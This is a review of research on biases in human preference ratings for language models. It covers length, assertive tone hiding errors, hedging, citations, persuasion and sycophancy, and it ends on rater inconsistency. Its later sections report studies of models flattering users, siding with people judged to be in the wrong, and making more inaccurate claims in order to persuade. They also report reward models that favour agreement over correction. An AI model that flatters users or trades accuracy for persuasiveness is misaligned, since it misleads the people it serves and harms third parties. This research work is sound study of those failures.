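Chen and colleagues analyzed ratings from PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced. Its 1,500 participants came from many countries. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Prolific's participants instead talked to two models side by side and voted for one. But the difference between rating and voting can't be the main reason for the conflict, because the people who favored longer answers in Arena and MultiPref also chose between two answers.

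When answers are very short, an extra sentence often supplies something the reader needs. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, models were told to keep replies under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. The answers still varied in length. The median was 57 words, and 12.9% of answers were cut off mid-sentence at the output limit. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while only 7% asked for a shorter one.

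Longer answers also tended to win in Arena, where answers were about three times as long as in PRISM, so the preference for length can't be due only to PRISM's answers being short. Chen and colleagues counted an unfinished ending as a defect, and length still had the largest effect when they held the number of defects constant. Longer answers in PRISM therefore didn't score better merely because the short ones were cut off.

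The two analyses also controlled for different things. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote them, where they appeared on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Later in each conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points. Prolific controlled for overall model strength, which moved its odds ratio only from 0.94 to 0.96. These controls change the size of the effect, but they don't explain why it is positive in one study and slightly negative in the other.

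A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted words, while Prolific describes its scores for surface features as proxies judged by a language model. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), an earlier paper on the same project, describes how GPT-4.1 scored finished conversations against a written rubric.

Prolific's verbosity score does not seem to be a simple word count. Only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the pair, and since the odds ratio is close to 1, about the same share of losing answers must have been wordier. That leaves most pairs with no wordier answer. Two models almost never write exactly the same number of words, so the score must be coarse or ignore small differences.

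A language model's verbosity ratings may also reflect whether the words are necessary. If so, Prolific's result is mostly about padding, and it is consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, in which people usually rejected answers that were longer without being more useful. Prolific similarly concludes that answers that are long because they are complete tend to win, while long, empty ones lose. Its participants described the same models as thorough and as producing "walls of text".

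The benefit of length may also level off. Going from 30 words to 100 can turn a fragment into a full answer, while going from 300 to 1,000 may only give the rater more to read. Prolific's participants had to exchange at least three messages with each model before voting, so replies of 300 words would have given them at least 1,800 words to read. A benefit that is large for short answers and shrinks or reverses for longer ones would fit both PRISM and the newer votes.

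None of these studies directly tested whether answers can become too long for raters. Chen and colleagues used the logarithm of the word count, which treats an increase from 30 to 60 words the same as one from 300 to 600. Each additional word therefore counts for less, but the formula can't show a length beyond which more words make raters like an answer less. Finding that length would require people to judge short, medium and very long answers to the same questions, with some of the longer answers adding useful content and others only padding.

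## Do confident and persuasive answers pass for correct ones?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what a rater's overall score measures and whether raters find errors when asked to look for them. Crowdworkers marked 2.2% of assertively worded chatbot answers as factually wrong, but the researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 24.6%. For cautiously worded answers, the figures were closer, at 7.1% and 12.5%.

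### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers used 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, getting a fact wrong, and "inconsistency", which meant changing information supplied in the request.

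Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to model the first group's score as a starting value minus a penalty for each kind of error the second group marked. Lasso sets a penalty to zero unless it helps predict the scores. Of the six kinds of error that kept a penalty, refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Lasso set the penalty to zero for four others, including harmful content and bad grammar, but each appeared in less than 1% of the texts, so the experiment couldn't show how much raters mind them.

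A small penalty could mean that the scorers didn't mind factual errors or that they didn't notice them. The second explanation is plausible, because even the people looking for errors found factual ones hard to judge. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 on refusals.

### Assertive wording hides errors

For the second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new answers and added hidden instructions to most of the prompts. They told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic" in one version, to sound cautious and unsure in another, and to use simple or complex language in two more. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers labeled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and used those labels to estimate the true rates.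 The figures below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As answers became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but about one eleventh as many in assertive ones. The pattern was the same for inconsistency. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in answers with complex language as in those with simple language.

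The researchers' percentages are rough. They correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the higher error rate in assertive answers could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. But chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers. The researchers could see the tone of the answers they labeled, and they describe their labels as useful but not strictly unbiased estimates.

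The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, and check both answers for seven kinds of error, so they had little time to look anything up.

A third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may like assertive answers, or good answers may come across as assertive. The hidden instructions help a little in separating these explanations. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores slightly, and asking for caution produced the lowest scores. But asking for caution also changed the content, so some of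 the lower scores were probably deserved. The refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one cautious reply to a question about sloe gin explained how to make regular gin instead.

### An answer to the wrong question

To check raters' attention, the first experiment included some answers written for a different prompt, so a request for a recipe might get a good guide to something else. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time.

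Pairing an answer with the wrong request makes it irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true. Raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked mismatched answers more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Their judgments of repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it affect their other judgments, a halo effect like the one Nisbett and Wilson found with the college instructor. Some raters may have used "incorrect" to mean "wrong for this question", but that wouldn't explain why they saw more contradictions. A developer who collects separate scores for accuracy, relevance and consistency may therefore be measuring one general impression several times.

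When people used a checklist to look for specific errors before giving an answer an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had no checklist.

### Hedged answers

If raters are more lenient with assertive answers, they might be harsher on hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the four preference datasets used to train an open reward model for expressions of certainty and doubt. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Since every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time.

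The penalty for hedging is small, and raters didn't reward strong claims of certainty. Such claims appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, a win rate of about 48%. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, plain statements did best, and hedged texts lost slightly more often than they won against either of the other types. Models tend to hedge when their answers are less reliable, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. Testing this would require pairs of texts that differ only in the hedge.

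Plain statements may be rated well because people already hear them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed certainty, people chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time, and they did so just as often when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore gain about as much trust by leaving out hedges as by expressing certainty.

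The reward model penalized hedges far more heavily than the raters had. Given similar openings, it scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty at 0.82 and hedges at −1.86. If the scores work as in the Bradley–Terry model, a plain statement would beat a hedge more than 99% of the time. The test was artificial because the openings contained no answer to judge, but its result fits the earlier results in which reward models turned mild human preferences for formatting into strong ones.

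### Longer explanations and more citations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Participants couldn't answer most of the questions themselves, so they had to rely on the model's explanation. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

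In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the certainty expressed in the model's answers and the length of its explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty and in answers with longer explanations.

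Steyvers and colleagues tested whether longer explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a participant rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the statistical evidence favored no real difference. The longer explanations did make participants more confident.

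The models' explanations didn't convey all the information in their internal probabilities about which answer was correct. When the researchers used those probabilities to score the answers, the correct one scored higher 75% to 78% of the time. That fell to 59% or 60% with ratings from people who had read the models' ordinary explanations.

Readers can check an answer's citations, but in one study irrelevant citations predicted winning about as well as supporting ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 12,000 votes on answers from models that could search the web, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page it cited and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model of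 the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but there may have been too few to measure one.

Many of the irrelevant citations were near misses, such as a page on a related subject or one that said something slightly different from the claim. A visitor would notice only by opening the page and reading it. Visitors did seem to respond to which sites an answer cited. Answers that cited social media and community platforms won slightly more often, and those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question.

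These are correlations, and longer answers also won more often on the site. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, so length may explain some of the apparent benefit of irrelevant citations. An experiment that replaced good citations with bad ones in the same answer would give a clearer result.

### Persuading with many claims

Political persuasion is a harder test, because the model is trying to change the reader's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.34 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, more than those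 told to use storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy the researchers tried.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

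The same trade-off appeared when the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Each language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the researchers sent the highest-scoring one. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

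False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, persuasion rises with the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about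 21 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Their checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The limits reduced everything the systems could say, so this result doesn't prove that making fewer claims made them less persuasive. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

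Assertive language did not explain the AI systems' lead over the human persuaders. The AI systems used fewer words that intensify a claim, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for this did not shrink their lead. A rater watching for a boastful tone could miss what makes these newer models persuasive.

Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

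These participants gave political opinions rather than choosing between two answers, so the results don't measure a bias in preference data. But someone who feels they have learned a lot from an answer has a reason to vote for it. Raters also normally vote within minutes, when an answer's effect on opinion is close to its strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

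### Is confidence a fair cue?

Raters who trust confident answers may be behaving sensibly, because a well-calibrated model is right more often when its answers sound confident. This was true to some extent even of the poorly calibrated models of 2023. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine of them, often asking for a statement of confidence, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But people in the capital cities test trusted confident answers much more than this difference justifies.

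People can use confidence well when it is reliable. In another version of that test, 25 players saw 50 questions with full answers. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on an incorrect one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. After each round they learned how they had done. When the AI system expressed certainty only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

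A few confident mistakes by the AI system led players to make worse choices even after its wording became reliable. In a version where it was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, players made the correct choice in only 86% of the remaining 30. When it instead expressed too little confidence five times, players recovered to 98%. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying, so these figures probably overstate how well the average player did.

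Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the analysis included only cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence. People's own answers didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. That limitation matters less for preference data, where a rater only has to decide which of two answers to doubt.

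The argument is weaker when the two answers come from different models. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of a set of hard questions. One model's answers all include "I think", which is honest, and the other's all include "certainly". This difference in confidence doesn't indicate a difference in accuracy. If raters who can't check the answers choose the second model's 55% of the time, that model leads by about 35 points on the rating scale that leaderboards use, even though it is no more accurate.

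A model trained on those votes would learn to stop hedging, because it would lose votes for expressing justified doubt but not for unjustified certainty. Some models trained on human ratings have also learned to defend wrong answers. Preference data could counter this if raters favored models whose confidence matched their accuracy, but in Prolific's HUMAINE votes from 2025 and 2026, the better-calibrated answer was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91).

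## Do raters reward answers that agree with them?

A user who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may prefer an answer that agrees. If people prefer such answers, preference data will reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthful answers also had an advantage.

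### What 15,000 comparisons rewarded

The Anthropic researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then used a regression to find the weights that best predicted people's choices, with the weighted sum of these values as the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Each weight shows how much a feature helps an answer get chosen when the other features are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that weren't used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

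No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which would raise it from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs stayed among the strongest features when the researchers left out parts of the data or other features, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a stronger effect. But these labels don't show whether the agreement was deserved, as it would be if the user said that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

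### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test what happens when the user is wrong. A language model wrote 4,096 paragraphs arguing for each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared it with a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", and with a paragraph explaining the mistake.

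The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored a sycophantic paragraph that agreed with a user's misconception above a one-sentence denial 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it rewards agreement, because the paragraph also gave a full argument and the denial gave none. When the alternative was a correction with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 considered most likely to be true, it still scored the sycophantic paragraph above the explained correction 45% of the time.

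The preference model did worse when it had to pick one answer from 4,096 that a model had written to defend a misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that picked a truthful answer whenever one was available would have picked a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time.

Five crowdworkers also compared each sycophantic paragraph with the explained correction, making 1,330 choices in total. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were told not to look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the experiment measured how easily a persuasive argument fools an outsider rather than how much people enjoy hearing that they are right. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that a keto diet is safe and effective for weight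 loss, and the researchers acknowledged that a few of their misconceptions might be true.

### When the user is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved agreement from sycophancy in three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid, then graded the answers from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The grading system matched people's judgments of inappropriate agreement on about 92% of 398 test examples.

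In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Among pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

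The gap depended on what the user had claimed. The table gives it in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

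Raters who prefer agreement with a valid claim may just be choosing the correct answer. A preference for agreement with an invalid claim is much better evidence of sycophancy, and this preference differed between datasets. Arena voters strongly favored answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored them. Each figure comes from more than 100 comparisons, but a figure based on only slightly more than 100 would have a margin of error above ten points.

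In both analyses, a language model classified answers as agreeable or not, so neither shows whether the raters felt flattered. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticized research on sycophancy for ignoring how people perceive it. Experiments in which people receive the advice themselves partly address that criticism.

### Advice about a quarrel

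In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a chatbot takes their side in a personal conflict. They released two experiments in October 2025 and added a third for publication in *Science* in March 2026.

In the hypothetical experiment, 804 people each imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that each poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. (This was a version from November 2024, before the April 2025 update that users found excessively flattering.) Participants read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a similar reply telling them they were in the wrong.

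In the live experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participants' behavior either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues checked that the approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

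Participants then answered the same questions in both experiments. The table shows how the average answer changed when the AI took their side.

| Measure | Hypothetical dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
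| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

The third experiment repeated the hypothetical one with 801 people, some of whom were told that a person had written the reply. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written, but the sycophantic reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. Sycophancy again raised the quality ratings, and across all three experiments the increase was between 9% and 15%.

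### Why approval and benefit come apart

A rating records how a reply seemed to the user when the conversation ended. The quality of the advice also depends partly on its later effects, including those on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the reply. When participants wrote a message to that person, 75% of those who had read disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice. A reward model trained on the quality ratings would learn to score reassurance higher, without any data on whether people apologized.

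Random error in ratings weakens the link between approval and benefit, but in these experiments the link was negative. A developer who chose the higher-rated reply would have chosen the one that made people less willing to put things right.

Participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which gave participants less reason to suspect that anything was missing. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People who sincerely want the truth may still rate sycophantic replies highly, partly because those replies sound impartial.

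The evidence of harm is strongest in the hypothetical disputes, where outsiders had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the disapproving model condemned people whatever they had done, so some of them may not have owed anyone an apology. The researchers also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not whether they repaired it.

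The experiments had no neutral reply either, so the 9% difference could come from a dislike of being scolded as much as from a liking for reassurance. The researchers explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a fair midpoint hard to create. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 study, did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another system to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

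### How strong is the preference?

Other experiments found little or no preference for sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot without knowing which model or instructions it used, then said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. If anything, they slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to one made more sycophantic. They did prefer GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, choosing it 5.6 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that people may like the amount of agreement chatbots already provide without wanting more. That would also fit the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic model was about as agreeable as commercial ones.

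People split roughly evenly on the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, perhaps partly because the flattery could be blatant. One example opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the "insightful question". People may recognize praise like this as flattery and still respond well to an answer that quietly accepts their version of events.

A small preference would also be hard to detect in 100 pairs. In Prolific's HUMAINE votes, the odds ratio for sycophancy was 1.33, or 1.12 after adjusting for the overall strength of the two models. An even contest has odds of 1 to 1, so an odds ratio of 1.12 makes them 1.12 to 1, and the more sycophantic answer wins

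1.12 / (1 + 1.12) = 52.8%

of the time. An odds ratio of 1.33 gives 57.1%. These figures are for answers that differ by one standard deviation in sycophancy. If they differ by two, the smaller odds ratio becomes 1.12 × 1.12, or about 1.25, and the more sycophantic answer wins 55.6% of the time.

With 100 pairs, a result near 50% is compatible with a true rate of either 52.8% or 57.1%. Reducing the margin of error to 2.8 points would take about 1,200 pairs. The LLM judges in the same study chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than chance would explain, so a developer who replaced human raters with those judges could reward flattery much more than people do.

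### Facts and personal advice

A model's agreement is informative only if it is more common when the user is right than when the user is wrong. On factual questions, people have some protection against a model that agrees too readily. They may know the answer or be able to look it up, and a good correction is useful to them because it explains where they went wrong. In the misconception experiment, the reward model nearly always rejected a bare denial but usually preferred an explained correction.

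A user who asks a model about a quarrel can't easily check the answer, because there is no reference book to consult. The model has heard only one side, and the user may want reassurance as much as advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

The preference data partly supports this distinction. When a claim was contested, raters in all three of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets favored agreement more on moral and interpersonal questions than on factual ones. The difference was about 12 points in Arena, 5 in HH-RLHF and 2 in Community Alignment.

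### Judging your own conversation

Raters gain little from praise for a question they didn't ask. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged answers to opinions that the researchers had generated, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to someone else's misconception, so neither group was the target of the flattery. Prolific's voters and the people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment judged replies addressed to them, and both groups favored agreement.

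As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Arena voters are real users, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF crowdworkers as playing the part of users. People who are only playing a part may find it easier to see that a serious problem calls for frank advice. But the two datasets also contain different questions and answers from different models, so the raters' role may not be the reason.

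Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised quality ratings by 9% both when people discussed their own conflict and when they imagined being a stranger on Reddit. Taking the user's point of view may therefore be enough to make people favor agreement, even when they have nothing at stake.

Asking paid raters to imagine being the user helps them judge whether an answer meets the user's needs, but it may also lead them to reward the answer that takes the user's side. Judging as an outsider doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because outsiders in the misconception experiment sometimes fell for a well-argued falsehood.

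## Do raters have stable preferences, and do they know what drives them?

Raters often contradict themselves within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons after three days and favored the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when their initial preference was stronger. They favored the same answer again in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one answer "slightly better", and in 74% of the other 46. The researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test models.

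These figures measure reliability, which is how often a person gives the same judgment when asked again. A reliable judgment can still be invalid, meaning it doesn't measure what the researcher intended. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but their choices don't measure accuracy.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people changed their answers almost at random when asked the same political questions again after a long gap. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data also contains non-attitudes. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a great deal when "don't know" is an option. Raters can often declare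 a tie, but that expresses the opinion that the two answers are equally good.

Other people form a preference while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences from whatever the question draws their attention to. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that the way people have to answer can also matter. When offered two bets, many people chose the one with a good chance of a small prize but put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. One explanation for this preference reversal is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize.

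A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn from it. The preference becomes a problem when it depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer appears first.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a similar conflict between scores and choices. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The scores and choices gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches involved a tie. For example, two answers might both score 5, but a rater comparing them would pick one. Scores and choices favored opposite answers in 14.2% of comparisons, about a third of the cases where both favored one answer. Some of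 these reversals may be ordinary disagreement between people rather than one person changing their mind.

The conflict also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small 2023 model. People then compared the selected answers with a stronger model's. When they chose the better answer, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When they scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, too close to tell apart with 553 test prompts.

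### How much do raters agree with each other?

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choice with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when only one side said "equal". That is only about 8 points above chance. Their raters said "equal" about 31% of the time and split the rest fairly evenly, so choosing at random in those proportions would have produced about 55% agreement.

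Disagreement between raters doesn't have to come from different tastes. Suppose two people have identical preferences, but each departs from them one time in five. They will give the same answer with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and each will agree with their own earlier judgment 68% of the time too. An agreement rate in the 60s or low 70s is therefore compatible with raters who want exactly the same thing but judge unreliably. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how often each rater agrees with themselves.

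In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were, and saw some pairs again later in reverse order. Each person's scores were highly stable, but different people often disagreed. Agreement between people was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These were judgments of similarity, not preferences, but they show that people can apply different standards consistently.

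The same could happen with a word like "helpful", which Ghafouri and colleagues note might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the raters again would not reveal these differences, because each would give the same answer as before.

### One greeting, three scores

PRISM participants sometimes sent the same prompt twice and got the same reply, which makes it possible to check their reliability even though the dataset wasn't designed for that. To find these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues converted prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looked for pairs from the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) met that definition.

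They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. It had no repeated prompts, so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This produced seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as near-identical prompts, and only 44 of those 65 had replies from the same model. In many of the other pairs, the person may have given different scores to different replies.

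In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts contained one that the researchers considered more harmful than the other, such as a request for a more graphic account of animal cruelty. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases came from people who rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers count as correct in the paper's appendix. Without these cases, the inconsistency rate is about 20%.

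The three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent are a better test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the share of raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points ranged from 5% on one pair to 24% on another.

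Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example of a reply | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard response to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral response to whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
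| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

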